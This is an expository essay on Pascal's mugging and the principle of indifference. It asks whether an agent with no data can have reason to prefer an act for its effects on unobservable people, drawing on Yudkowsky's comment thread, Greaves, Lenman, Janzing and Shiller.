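# Can an Agent Without Any Data Have Reason to Prefer One Act for Its Effects on People It Cannot Observe?

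## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its acts will bring about. On the standard account, the agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average. This account does not limit where the outcomes occur, so they may include the fate of people the agent will never see or hear from, such as people in the far future, in a distant galaxy, or in a larger world that runs ours as a computer simulation. The question is whether an agent with no data about such people can have reason to prefer one act to another because of what the acts might do to them.

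The question took this form in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3^^^^3 people from outside our world. That number is far too large to write out in digits. He worried that such remote possibilities would control the decisions of an agent that multiplied probabilities by stakes. The problem soon reached academic philosophy when Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) rewrote it as a dialogue in which Pascal hands over his wallet, and credited Yudkowsky with the name.

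### The exchange about QWERTYUIOP

One early objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post left out the stranger. The commenter, whom later commenters identify as Tom McCabe, granted that typing QWERTYUIOP might lead to near-infinite death and suffering in the "real world" if whoever runs our simulation had programmed it oddly enough. He typed the letters anyway, because "there's no entanglement which drives the probabilities in that direction". He meant that he saw no systematic connection between the keystrokes and the remote people that would make typing more likely to kill them than to save them. On his argument, the two possibilities cancel and give him no reason to avoid typing.

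Another commenter agreed, arguing that there is no evidence either way about the keystrokes, so the probability that they destroy the universe stays at its prior, and the probability that they save it is, "as far as we know, exactly the same". Yudkowsky questioned the word "exactly", replying that these are two different scenarios, and asked what would happen if an artificial agent calculated both probabilities without already wanting them to match. Later in the thread he wrote that such an agent "won't want the differential to be zero, it will just compute it."

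This report starts from a question asked in reply: "How can a computation arrive at a nonzero differential, starting with zero data?" The questioner was apparently McCabe again, since the example that follows is his. He imagined asking a rational AI for the probability that his typing QWERTYUIOP will save 3^^^^3 lives. The AI, he wrote, knows nothing about the causal interactions between him and those lives, because they are unobservable.

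Both men thought that a sane agent ignores remote possibilities and types what it likes, but they disagreed about whether the arithmetic would support this. Yudkowsky wrote in the same comment that an agent with a nonzero differential would behave unreasonably, and he had ended his post by admitting that he had no satisfactory solution.

### The difference written out

A *hypothesis* is a description of how the world might be, detailed enough to determine how likely each outcome is under each act the agent could take. One hypothesis might be that nobody exists outside our world, and another might be that somebody does and that a certain string of letters will save them. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before any observation. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own values. The *expected utility* of an act is the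 average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The usual rule, as worded in the reference entry on the mugging problem at the discussion forum LessWrong, is to choose the actions with greater expected utility.

Take two acts, a (typing the letters) and b (leaving the keyboard alone). Write P(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and U(a, h) for the utility that the agent expects from act a if h is true. The expected-utility difference between the acts is then

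EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(h) × [U(a, h) − U(b, h)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. This is what Yudkowsky and his critics meant by the differential.

Any hypothesis on which the two acts do equally well adds nothing to this sum. An agent can therefore be quite sure that enormous numbers of unobservable people exist, and that most of them are suffering, without having any reason to type or not to type. Even if the agent is certain that its keystrokes change the fate of a whole population, the sum is still zero if it thinks a rescue and a massacre of the same size are equally likely.

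The formula simplifies when the stakes are N lives that stand or fall together. Suppose that each life saved counts +1 and each life taken counts −1, and that the two acts are alike in every other respect. Let s(a) be the overall probability, averaged over the hypotheses, that the N people are saved if the agent does a, and k(a) the probability that they are killed. Then EU(a) is N × [s(a) − k(a)], the same holds for b, and subtraction gives

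EU(a) − EU(b) = N × { [s(a) − s(b)] − [k(a) − k(b)] }.

The difference is the number of lives multiplied by the part in braces, which is the change in the probability that they are saved minus the change in the probability that they are killed. Suppose typing raises the chance of rescue by 3 in 10^20 and the chance of slaughter by 2 in 10^20, so that the part in braces is 1 in 10^20. With ten billion people at stake, the difference is a ten-billionth of a life, which an itchy finger outweighs. With 10^30 people at stake, it is ten billion lives. If typing raised both chances by 3 in 10^20, the difference would be zero for any finite N.

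The word "exactly" mattered so much because multiplying by a large N leaves a difference of zero unchanged but magnifies any other difference. Yudkowsky gave the example of a probability difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Multiplied by 3^^^^3, it is still 3^^^^3 for practical purposes. Some commenters objected that the badness of deaths does not grow in proportion to their number. If it levels off, a smaller number replaces N. But so long as the goodness of rescues levels off in the same way, the difference keeps its sign, and a difference of zero stays zero.

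The formula also gives a short answer to McCabe's question, though probably not one that would have satisfied him. It has no term for observations. An agent needs only a prior and a utility function to compute the sum; it uses observations later, to revise P(h). So an agent with no data can get a nonzero difference from an uneven prior, just as a result of zero comes from a prior that happens to be even in the relevant place. The hard part is explaining why an agent should have one prior rather than the other. Yudkowsky remarked briefly in the thread that priors must come from some computable procedure, preferably a good one, since an agent that starts with nonsense will not learn its way to sensible beliefs.

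Six years later, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky described the whole problem as arising from combining conventional decision theory with conventional epistemology "in the obvious way". In the formula, epistemology supplies the P(h), and decision theory supplies the utilities and the instruction to multiply and add. Someone who dislikes the result can look for the fault in either theory.

### What "zero data" can mean

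The phrase "zero data" fits at least three different states of evidence, and the commenters moved between them without notice.

Read literally, the question is about an agent that has a prior and a utility function but has observed nothing, a *zero-data agent* for short. It has not learned that there are keyboards, or people, or a world with regular laws. No human has ever been in that position, but formal models of learning start there. Any preference the agent has at that point comes entirely from its design.

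McCabe's AI is much better off. It understands what typing is and presumably knows a good deal of physics and English. It lacks only observations that bear on the remote people: nothing it has seen would be likelier if the keystrokes save them than if the keystrokes kill them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows what follows. Let h+ be a hypothesis on which typing saves the N people, h− one on which it kills them, and E everything the agent has observed. Then

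P(h+ | E) / P(h− | E) = [P(h+) / P(h−)] × [P(E | h+) / P(E | h−)],

where P(h+ | E) is the probability of h+ given E. If E is equally likely on both hypotheses, the last factor is 1, and the ratio after a lifetime of observation is the ratio in the prior. An agent that began by giving h+ three chances in a million and h− two will still rank them three to two. The separate probabilities can fall, for instance if the agent learns something that makes all simulation stories less credible, but they fall together.

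The zero-data agent is of more than technical interest because someone with plenty of data can be in the same position. Suppose a well-read adult's evidence, E, is equally likely on every hypothesis on which typing matters to the others. Learning E then multiplies the expected difference typing makes to them by a positive factor, so its sign doesn't change, and on this topic the adult is in the same position as the agent without data. This is a strong supposition. Group the hypotheses into pairs, with typing rescuing the others on one and killing them on the other. If E fits some pairs better than others, it shifts the agent's weights between pairs. With an uneven prior, that may change the sign even though E doesn't favor rescue over slaughter within any pair. If the agent began with every pair balanced, the expected difference stays at zero in either case.

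In the third state, the agent's observations bear on the remote people indirectly, as the mugger's threat does. Several participants in the 2007 thread held that his words must be at least weak evidence, because people keep their word more often than they would by chance. One imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and had always carried them out. Another looked for evidence even in the keyboard case, since the operator of the simulation might have planted the thought of QWERTYUIOP in McCabe's mind. A commenter called Mitchell proposed a more systematic method. He would assume that our physics holds in all possible worlds, estimate how often their inhabitants build simulations and what those simulations are like, and derive the probabilities from those estimates. He conceded, "Garbage in, garbage out," but said that with enough assumptions one does get an answer.

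Nobody in these examples observes the people at stake. The agent observes a promise, a track record or a law of physics, and relies on a hypothesis that connects what it observes to those people. McCabe moves from "totally unobservable" to "knows literally nothing" with only a "because", and that step needs an argument. It holds only if nothing the agent can observe is evidence of how its act would affect the others. This may well be true of QWERTYUIOP, but it does not follow merely from the fact that the people cannot be observed.

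### The possible answers

The difference might be exactly zero. To establish this, a defender of McCabe must show that the change in the chance of rescue equals the change in the chance of slaughter under the prior the agent ought to have. Seeing no reason for the two changes to differ is not enough, unless some principle implies that they are therefore equal. If the difference is zero, the decision depends only on ordinary considerations and not on the remote people.

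Alternatively, the difference is nonzero, and the choice of prior determines its size and sign. A program will compute such a number from nearly any prior, including a silly one, so the number alone does not show that the agent has a *reason* to type or to refrain. To show that, someone has to defend the prior, or at least the feature of it that determines the sign. Two agents with the same empty record and different priors may compute opposite signs, and we would have to be able to say which of them, if either, is mistaken.

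The difference may also have no determinate value. On this view, ignorance this deep doesn't justify any single set of probabilities. Many sets are permissible. Typing is better on some of them and worse on others, and the agent has no reason to choose one set over another. A commenter named Andrew came close to this view in the thread. He said his point was not that two huge numbers cancel exactly, but that Yudkowsky was making up all the numbers and then insisting that the difference be positive. "Let the differential be negative," Yudkowsky answered. "Same problem." His reply is fair if there is a single number to find, positive or negative, but Andrew's complaint can also be read as doubting that there is one.

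An undetermined difference is easy to confuse with a difference of zero, because in both cases the agent has no reason to prefer one act. Offering the agent five dollars to type the letters distinguishes the two cases. If the acts were exactly tied, the money breaks the tie and the agent should type. If the difference was undetermined and N is large, the money will usually leave it undetermined, since some permissible probabilities still make typing worse by far more than five dollars.

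The answer may differ depending on the agent's evidence. The commenter who sided with McCabe about the keyboard also said that the mugger's threat "massively tips the expected utility balance". These views are consistent because the mugger's statement gives the agent evidence that is missing in the keyboard case.

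## Under what conditions do possible good and bad effects cancel exactly?

McCabe's claim that saving and killing cancel out depends on a small piece of mathematics, which gives conditions under which the expected-utility difference is exactly zero. Anyone who agrees with McCabe has to show that keystrokes and simulated populations meet those conditions, because the mathematics alone doesn't establish that they do.

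### A proof by pairing

Write D(h) for U(a, h) − U(b, h), which is how much better typing does than leaving the keyboard alone if hypothesis h is true. The expected-utility difference is the sum of P(h) × D(h) over all the hypotheses. Now suppose that we can sort the hypotheses on which D(h) is not zero into pairs, with none left over, so that the two members h and h′ of each pair satisfy

P(h′) = P(h) and D(h′) = −D(h).

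Each pair then adds

P(h) × D(h) + P(h′) × D(h′) = P(h) × D(h) − P(h) × D(h) = 0

to the sum. The remaining hypotheses add nothing, because the acts do equally well on them, so the difference is zero. With infinitely many hypotheses, the proof also needs a sum that comes out the same in whatever order we add the terms, which can fail when the number of people at stake has no upper limit.

The proof works for any size of D(h), whatever D(h) measures. Some commenters wanted to replace the lives with units of "disutility" to avoid doubts about how much an enormous number of lives is worth, and the proof covers that version too.

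Pairing guarantees a difference of zero, but the difference is also zero if the acts do equally well on every hypothesis with nonzero probability. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that, on straightforward physical assumptions, 3^^^^3 people would not fit into the region of space and time that anyone's acts can reach, so the probability of affecting them would be "literally zero". But he thought it unreasonable to assume that our apparent physics also holds outside a simulation. An agent that gives even a small probability to different physics outside can't use this argument to conclude that the difference is zero.

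Unequal terms can also balance by accident. Suppose typing saves six million people on one hypothesis and kills two million on each of three others, and all four are equally probable. The sum is zero, although no two of the hypotheses cancel each other. If typing saved one more person on the first hypothesis, the sum would no longer be zero. An agent could discover such a balance only by computing the whole sum, so anyone who wants to argue in advance that the sum is zero needs a symmetry instead.

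### Exchanging the acts, or exchanging saving and killing

Two hypotheses are *mirror hypotheses* if they are alike except that an act that helps under one does equal harm under the other. There are two ways to construct a hypothesis's mirror image.

One hypothesis is that typing kills N people and leaving the keyboard alone has no effect on them. If we exchange the acts, we get the hypothesis that leaving the keyboard alone kills the N people and typing has no effect on them. This swaps the utilities of the two acts, so D changes sign.

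Greaves uses this exchange in *Cluelessness*, a paper on how anyone can judge acts by their consequences when most consequences are unforeseeable. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly alters other people's journeys, which alters which children they conceive, and everything those children do follows from the decision to help. Helping might lead to one remote outcome and walking on to another, or the other way round. Greaves finds it plausible that a rational agent must give these two possibilities exactly equal probability. If so, such effects contribute "precisely zero" to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on.

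Greaves's zero is an expectation, and the actual effects will almost never add up to zero. She compares them to a random walk, a series of independent steps that are equally likely to go up or down by the same amount. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a million effects would typically leave a balance of around a thousand steps in one direction. The agent's expectation can be zero even when the true total is large because the agent doesn't know which direction that will be.

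Alternatively, we can keep the acts the same and swap saving with killing. Typing then saves the N people, and not typing still has no effect. Andrew, the commenter who accused Yudkowsky of making up the numbers, had this swap in mind when he wrote that anyone who entertains such huge stakes must admit that they may have the sign wrong.

The two exchanges put different conditions on the prior. If exchanging the acts leaves the prior unchanged, the chances of rescue are equal, s(a) = s(b), and so are the chances of slaughter, k(a) = k(b). Typing then makes neither outcome more likely. If exchanging saving and killing leaves the prior unchanged, then s(a) = k(a) and s(b) = k(b). Each act is then as likely to save as to kill, but typing may still make both outcomes more likely. McCabe seems to have asserted both conditions, since he wrote that "my actions do not alter the expected future state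 of the universe", and then that he could just as easily end up saving lives as killing people.

If taking a life is worse than saving one is good, it matters which symmetry the agent can defend. In the earlier case, typing raises the chances of killing and of saving by 3 in 10^20 each, with 10^30 people at stake. The difference in expected value was zero because a killing counted as much as a rescue. If a killing counts double, the difference is 10^30 × (3 − 6)/10^20, or minus thirty billion. But if the agent's prior is symmetric between the acts, the difference is zero however he weighs killing against saving.

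In the keyboard case, neither exchange obviously produces an exact counterpart. A simulation that reacts to QWERTYUIOP is a slightly different machine from one that reacts to its absence, and a rescue requires that people were already in danger, while a slaughter does not. These differences could make one possibility in a pair slightly more probable than the other.

### How exact the match must be

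One commenter suggested that anyone who found 3^^^^3 people physically impossible could consider 10^50 instead, and that the problem might remain. Suppose that typing saves 10^50 lives under one hypothesis and takes 10^50 lives under its mirror image, that not typing has no effect under either, and that each hypothesis has a probability of 10^−40. The first hypothesis adds ten billion lives to the expected value of typing and the second subtracts ten billion, so the expected difference between typing and not typing is zero.

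Now lower the probability of the slaughter hypothesis by one part in a million. The difference becomes

10^50 × 10^−40 × 10^−6 = 10^4,

or 10,000 lives in favor of typing. The two probabilities are only 10^−46 apart, a gap that nobody could detect by consulting their own sense of what is likely, and yet it outweighs any ordinary reason to leave the keyboard alone.

More generally, if N lives are at stake on each hypothesis, the probability is p and the mismatch is a fraction ε of p, then the difference in expected lives is N × p × ε. To keep it below one life in the example, the partners' probabilities have to match to within one part in ten billion. If the probability were 10^−60 instead of 10^−40, N × p would be only a ten-billionth of a life, and we could drop one partner without much effect. Near-symmetry can therefore be enough when the probabilities are small enough for the stakes,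 but it is not enough for 3^^^^3 lives, as Yudkowsky's googolplex example showed.

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson use the same arithmetic to set out the case for giving priority to the far future. They argue that if an agent values options by their expected value, even slight changes in the probabilities of a good or bad long-term future can determine which option is best, because so much is at stake. Such slight changes threaten McCabe's conclusion, but in this argument they are a reason to act.

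Pascal's original wager obscures the question of exact cancellation because its rewards and punishments are infinite. Yudkowsky observed in his post that infinities are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that an infinite reward from one god cancels an infinite punishment from another. Unequal probabilities don't affect this argument, since any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. (Strictly, infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero.) With finite stakes, a difference in probability changes the total expected utility, so, as one commenter put it, there is still a Pascal's wager to be had "as long as there is any imperfection in the mirror".

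### Same complexity, same evidence

Another commenter, who agreed with McCabe, gave a reason to accept one premise of the proof, P(h′) = P(h). "The reversed hypothesis has the same complexity as the original hypothesis," he wrote, and the same evidence supports it. If an agent's prior depends only on a hypothesis's complexity, the two hypotheses start out equally probable. If the evidence then fits both equally well, they stay equally probable by Bayes' theorem. The other premise, D(h′) = −D(h), needs no separate argument, because the reversed hypothesis is by definition the one on which the effect has the opposite sign.

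He did not show that the reversed hypothesis is equally complex, and whether it is may depend on how one measures complexity. He also considered only one hypothesis and its reversal, but the proof requires a partner for every hypothesis on which the act matters. Someone else in the thread tried to supply all the partners at once, arguing that the conceivable divine rewards and punishments for any action are infinite in number and range, so the incentives must all balance. But even infinitely many partners don't guarantee a balance unless each has the right probability.

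### Indifference about causes and about mechanisms

A natural way to justify equal probabilities is the *principle of indifference* (an older name is the "principle of insufficient reason"), which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The results depend on which possibilities one applies it to. In *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Janzing (2021) argues that the order in which one applies the principle matters when some of the possibilities are causes and others are effects.

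His illustration is a device with three entrances at the top and three exits at the bottom. A ball that enters at entrance 1 can leave by exit 2 or 3. A ball that enters at entrance 2 or 3 always leaves by exit 1. There are four possible routes, and we could give each a probability of 1/4. Or we could give each entrance a probability of 1/3 and divide that equally among the exits the ball can reach from there.

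| Route | Equal weight to each route | Entrance first, then exit |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance 1 to exit 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Entrance 1 to exit 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Entrance 2 to exit 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Entrance 3 to exit 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If we give each route equal weight, the probability that the ball went in at entrance 1 is 1/2, simply because that entrance has more exits below it. Janzing thinks this is irrational if all we know is how the channels run, since the channels don't influence where the ball goes in.

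He gives a second example, known as Pearl's puzzle. Three people, A, B and C, may or may not go to a party, which makes eight combinations. A and B decide independently, but C will stay home if both of them go, which rules out the combination in which all three attend. If we give the other seven equal probability, the chance that A goes falls from 1/2 to 3/7, and A's decision is no longer independent of B's. Learning how C reacts to A and B should not change our beliefs about them in this way. We can avoid this by again starting with the causes. We first give each of the four combinations of A's and B's decisions a probability of 1/4, then divide that probability between C's remaining options.

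*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) had already recommended applying maximum entropy in causal order, because applying it to everything at once creates unwanted dependencies. Maximum entropy is a generalization of indifference that picks the most spread-out probabilities compatible with what one knows. Janzing tries to explain why the causal order is right. He assumes that one process sets the cause and a separate process produces the effect from it, and that neither carries information about the other. So he applies indifference once to the values of the cause and once to the functions that could connect cause to effect, where a function assigns one effect to each value of the cause. If every function is equally probable, every effect is equally probable for each value of the cause. Anything we learn about which combinations can occur then rules out some causes and some functions,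 and the rest stay equally probable.

Janzing admits that his case for distinguishing the two is informal. It does not apply if someone tells us only that the ball took one of the four routes and we know of no mechanism that confines it to them. It is then reasonable to give each route equal weight.

Janzing writes about inference rather than decisions, but we can extend his approach to the keyboard by treating the act as the cause and the fate of the remote people as the effect. The agent freely chooses the act, and the formula for the expected-utility difference doesn't include the act's probability, so we need to apply indifference only to the mechanism. Suppose each act can save the N people, kill them or leave them alone. There are then nine possible mechanisms, one for each function from the two acts to the three outcomes. If each mechanism has a probability of 1/9, both acts have a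 1/3 chance of each outcome, and the expected-utility difference is zero.

By the same pairing proof, the difference between the acts is zero. The acts have the same result on three of the functions, and the other six form three pairs in which the acts' results are swapped. If the agent counts quick deaths and slow deaths separately, each act has four possible outcomes and a 1/2 chance of killing. Saving and killing are then no longer equally likely, but the chances are the same for both acts, so the difference between them is still zero.

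Indifference over whole combinations can mislead an agent making a choice. Suppose A is deciding whether to go to the party and cares only about B going, which is worth N to A. Among the seven combinations, B attends in one of the three where A goes and in two of the four where A stays at home. By this count, B's chance of attending is 1/3 if A goes and 1/2 if A does not, so the expected-utility difference is −N/6, which gives A a reason to stay at home. But B decides independently, so A's choice has no effect on B. If we assign probabilities to A and B before considering C, B's chance is 1/2 either way and the difference disappears.

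The extension to free choice assumes that the mechanism does not depend on what the agent will choose. Janzing rules out cases where someone picks the cause and the function together so that they fit. A simulation's operator might do something similar by predicting what a person will type and arranging the consequences to match. Even without such an operator, the zero comes from giving all nine functions equal probability, which treats typing and not typing as interchangeable. Someone who doubts that ignorance justifies equal probabilities will also doubt it for the functions.

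## Does having no evidence justify treating opposite effects as equally likely?

McCabe had no observations showing that his opposite hypotheses were equally probable, so his estimate of zero depends on something like the principle of indifference. Greaves says philosophers widely agree that this principle is false.

She states it for *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Two propositions are *evidentially symmetric* for someone who has no more reason to believe one than the other. Take any mutually exclusive propositions Q1, …, Qn that are evidentially symmetric for an agent, and let Q be the proposition that one of them is true. The principle then requires

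C(Qi | Q) = C(Qj | Q) for every i and j,

where C is any credence function that the agent could rationally have. If the propositions cover all the possibilities, each gets a credence of 1/n.

Treating opposite possibilities as equally likely looks obviously right in some cases. Suppose you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, and not whether the coin is fair. Greaves thinks you should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, because any other number would be arbitrary.

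### Red or not red

Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single color. The book is either red or not red, and you have no evidence about which, so the principle seems to give red a credence of 1/2. But the book is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other color. Greaves points out in her lecture slides that this list gives red a credence of 1/5, which is inconsistent with 1/2.

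One could reply that neither list is a natural place to apply the principle. Nothing about the world settles whether turquoise is a separate color or a kind of blue, so the number of colors is partly up to us. Greaves accepts this reply for the book, and thinks the principle may not apply there. She also mentions the philosopher Roger White's suggestion that the mistake lies in calling "red" and "not red" evidentially symmetric, not in the principle.

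The same problem can arise in the typing case. Suppose that either typing or not typing will kill the N people. If we treat these two possibilities as equally likely, each has a probability of 1/2. But typing might kill them because an operator reads the letters, or because a program scans for them. If we count those as separate possibilities and treat all three as equally likely, the probability that typing will kill them rises to 2/3. Typing becomes the more dangerous act only because we described that side in more detail.

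Continuous quantities are harder because there may be several natural ways to measure the same thing. Puzzles of this type are associated with Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician. In one such puzzle, some remote people will die whatever the agent does, and the agent knows only that r, the number of deaths if it types divided by the number if it doesn't, is between 1/3 and 3. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over the values of r, the probability that typing is the deadlier act is 3/4, because the whole interval has length 8/3 and the part above 1 has length 2.

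But the agent could instead have divided the deaths if it doesn't type by the deaths if it does. That ratio, 1/r, also lies between 1/3 and 3. Spreading credence evenly over its values gives a probability of 3/4 that *not* typing is deadlier. The agent has the same information in both calculations, and neither ratio is more natural than the other.

Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that we should give up the principle altogether. In their view, only knowledge of frequencies and mechanisms constrains our credences, so ignorance alone places no constraint on them.

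### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman used this difficulty in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to argue against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and kills everybody except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Without Richard's moment of compassion, Hitler would never have been born, so Hitler's victims are in a sense Richard's victims too.

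Richard wasn't unusually unlucky in sparing an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has on the order of 2^100 places in Angie's generation, vastly more than the number of people alive at the time. The same people must therefore fill many of the places, and most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century could count Hitler among them. Ordinary acts also have effects of this kind, as Greaves's example of the old lady showed.

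*Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for a 2009 MIT ethics course, summarizes Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust changed who was born afterwards on an enormous scale. If the rightness of an act depends on all its actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly. Since we plainly can tell, Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

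The usual answer is to judge acts by their expected consequences, because nobody in Richard's position could have foreseen Hitler, and killing Angie might equally well have led to someone as bad. Lenman did not accept this answer in his article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. A post with the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes four of his reasons.

One of them is the difficulty about the book. To show that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, the consequentialist must divide the possible futures in a principled way and give them equal probability, and Lenman doubted that this could be done. The post replies that the consequentialist doesn't have to do this. If someone suggests that the child you are about to save may be the ancestor of a future Hitler, that is no reason against saving the child unless they can show that saving the child makes a future Hitler more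 likely.

This may be a good reply in a debate, where it matters who has the burden of proof. It is less useful to an agent computing an expected-utility difference, because the formula requires a probability for every hypothesis, and "nobody has given me a reason" is not a probability. Greaves sides with Lenman on this point. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that helping someone will lead to the worse of two remote outcomes, and admits she has no reason for it. Greaves says that without some kind of indifference principle, we could not criticize her.

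Lenman also thought that a consequentialist has only an extremely weak reason to save a life, because the one life you can see yourself saving is tiny compared with all the unknown consequences. Some trivial acts might happen to have no vast consequences, so the reasons for them would not be weakened in this way. A consequentialist would then, absurdly, have stronger reasons for those acts than for saving lives. Both the forum post and the handout from MIT answer that a life is not worth less because other lives are also at stake. In the formula, saving the child adds +1, and a remote term of exactly zero leaves the total at +1 however many lives that term covers. This answers Lenman's objection, but only if the remote term really is zero.

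Lenman's remaining complaint is that we can arrive at zero in two very different ways, either by knowing that an act will have no significant effects or by knowing that its effects will be massive but having no idea what they are. He called it "surely a sophistry" to treat these alike. The forum post accepts that they differ, but argues that they call for different feelings rather than different choices. On this view, if the gods gave you a box and told you only that opening it would either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, you should feel anguish about the box and badly want to know more, even though your ignorance would give you no reason to open it or leave it shut.

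Suppose opening a box is equally likely to kill N people or save N people, and leaving it shut does nothing. The expected value of opening it is zero. If you could find out beforehand which it would do, you would open it only when it saves people, so the information would be worth N/2 lives in expectation. Opening a box you knew to be empty also has an expected value of zero, but more information about that box would be worth nothing. Lenman was right that the two zeros are different, but the difference doesn't affect what to do when no investigation is possible.

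### Chance instead of ignorance

Shiller tries to avoid the problem without relying on ignorance. He argues that if many events are matters of objective chance, most acts don't have huge remote consequences. If you shuffle a deck fairly, where you put the three of diamonds beforehand makes no difference to the probability of drawing it. If the generations between Angie and the twentieth century shuffled events in a similar way, killing her might have prevented Hitler himself without making someone just like him any less likely.

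Shiller measures an act's influence by its *probability shift*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes the act makes to the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A way of tossing a coin that makes heads 60% likely produces a shift of 0.1 compared with a fair toss. Buying a brand of cereal would have massive consequences if it shifted the probability of genocide in the next century by 0.02, but Shiller wouldn't call a shift of 10^−20 massive. He thinks ordinary acts typically shift the probabilities of outcomes we care about only slightly.

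Shiller's argument relies on how the world works, so an agent that knows nothing about the world can't use it. It also doesn't show that opposite effects are exactly equally likely. In the earlier example with 10^30 people, a change of one part in 10^20 in the chance of rescue was worth ten billion lives. Shiller's argument may be enough for worries about breakfast cereal and the next few centuries, but McCabe needs exact equality for 3^^^^3 people.

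### Greaves's counterpart stories

Sixteen years after Lenman, Greaves replied that rationality often requires exactly equal credences. She grants him that the argument from expected value needs an indifference principle, and that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. But almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalization, so a restricted version of the indifference principle could still be true. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction for most cases, but she thinks we can recognize some cases in which equal credence is clearly correct.

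For any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a counterpart in which walking on leads to him, and Greaves finds it intuitively clear that the two deserve equal credence. We can then decide by the foreseeable effects. In this "simple" cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, we have no idea which act will turn out better, but our ignorance doesn't undermine our decision.

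The division problem arises for "red" and "not red" because "not red" lumps together all the other colors, so we can split it without splitting "red." It does not come back when two stories differ only in which act leads to which result, because any detail we add to one has a match in the other. If we distinguish an operator who reads the keystrokes from a program that scans for them, we must also distinguish an operator who notices that nobody has typed anything from a program that checks for it. We then have four possibilities instead of two, and the two that involve typing still get half the probability.

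Exchanging the acts turns r, the ratio of deaths, into 1/r. If the exchange must leave the agent's credences unchanged, r is as likely to be above 1 as below it, so neither act is more likely to be the deadlier one. An even spread of credence over r doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does an even spread over 1/r. Many other distributions do, including an even spread over the logarithm of r. The agent doesn't have to choose among them to know that typing and not typing are equally dangerous.

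So the restricted principle is consistent, unlike the unrestricted one. To argue that it is also true, Greaves relies mainly on intuition and on how much we would lose without it. Doctors and statisticians commonly start from a "flat" prior, which spreads probability evenly before the data come in. Greaves says that someone who refused to assume anything of this kind would have no grounds for believing the doctor about the probability of having a disease after a positive test.

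But a flat prior can be useful in medicine without being exactly right. Suppose a drug cures 60 of 100 patients. A statistician who began by treating all possible cure rates as equally likely will now give the next patient a 59.8% chance of being cured. A second statistician, who began by weighting each cure rate in proportion to its size, will say 60.2%. Before the trial, their estimates were 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, so the data have almost eliminated their disagreement. With the simulated people, no data ever arrive to correct a small bias in the prior, and the number of lives magnifies its effect.

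Elinor Mason defends indifference on practical grounds in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). She thinks we cannot give the principle any independent support, but that practical rationality would be impossible without it, for consequentialists and everyone else. If she is right, we have to treat unforeseeable effects as canceling in order to make decisions at all. That is a good reason to act as though opposite effects were equally likely, but it isn't evidence that their probabilities are exactly equal, and an agent that can calculate them might find that they differ.

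### An agent that has learned nothing

Greaves's reader knows about roads, old ladies and dictators, and can see at once that two stories match. A zero-data agent has observed nothing that favors one story over its counterpart, but it has also observed nothing that favors "red" over "not red", or an orderly universe over a chaotic one. Because its evidence favors no possibility over any other, it can't use that evidence to decide which possibilities deserve equal credence. A person uses intuition to decide this, but the agent has only whatever its designer put into it.

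The designer could make the matching mechanical by giving the agent two possible outputs, 0 and 1, and defining the counterpart of any hypothesis as the same description with 0 and 1 exchanged. The agent can then construct the counterpart without knowing what typing is. If its prior always gives a description and its counterpart equal probability, the difference is zero by the pairing proof. But the prior has this property because the designer chose it, not because the agent discovered it, and a designer with other aims might choose a prior without it.

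It is also unclear which possibilities the agent should treat as interchangeable. QWERTYUIOP is one of about 141 trillion (26^10) strings of ten letters. Suppose the agent is sure that exactly one of these strings kills the N people, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. It then has no reason to prefer typing one string to another. But typing QWERTYUIOP kills N/141 trillion people in expectation, while leaving the keyboard alone kills no one. If N is 3^^^^3, that is a very good reason not to type.

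Another agent might think of its options as "act" and "do nothing", and exchange those. It would consider each equally likely to be the deadly one, and get zero. Both agents have applied indifference to counterparts, but they disagree because they began with different ideas of what the alternatives to typing are, and neither has made any observation that shows which idea is correct. The agent that counts strings could also get zero by treating saving as the counterpart of killing. It would then have to think that exactly one string saving N people is as likely as exactly one string killing N people. But this is a different symmetry, which Greaves's argument about exchanging the acts doesn't support.

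People know more about what their alternatives are than these agents do. That makes it easier for them to tell a counterpart story, but it also gives them reasons to think one story less likely than the other.

### Slight reasons on either side

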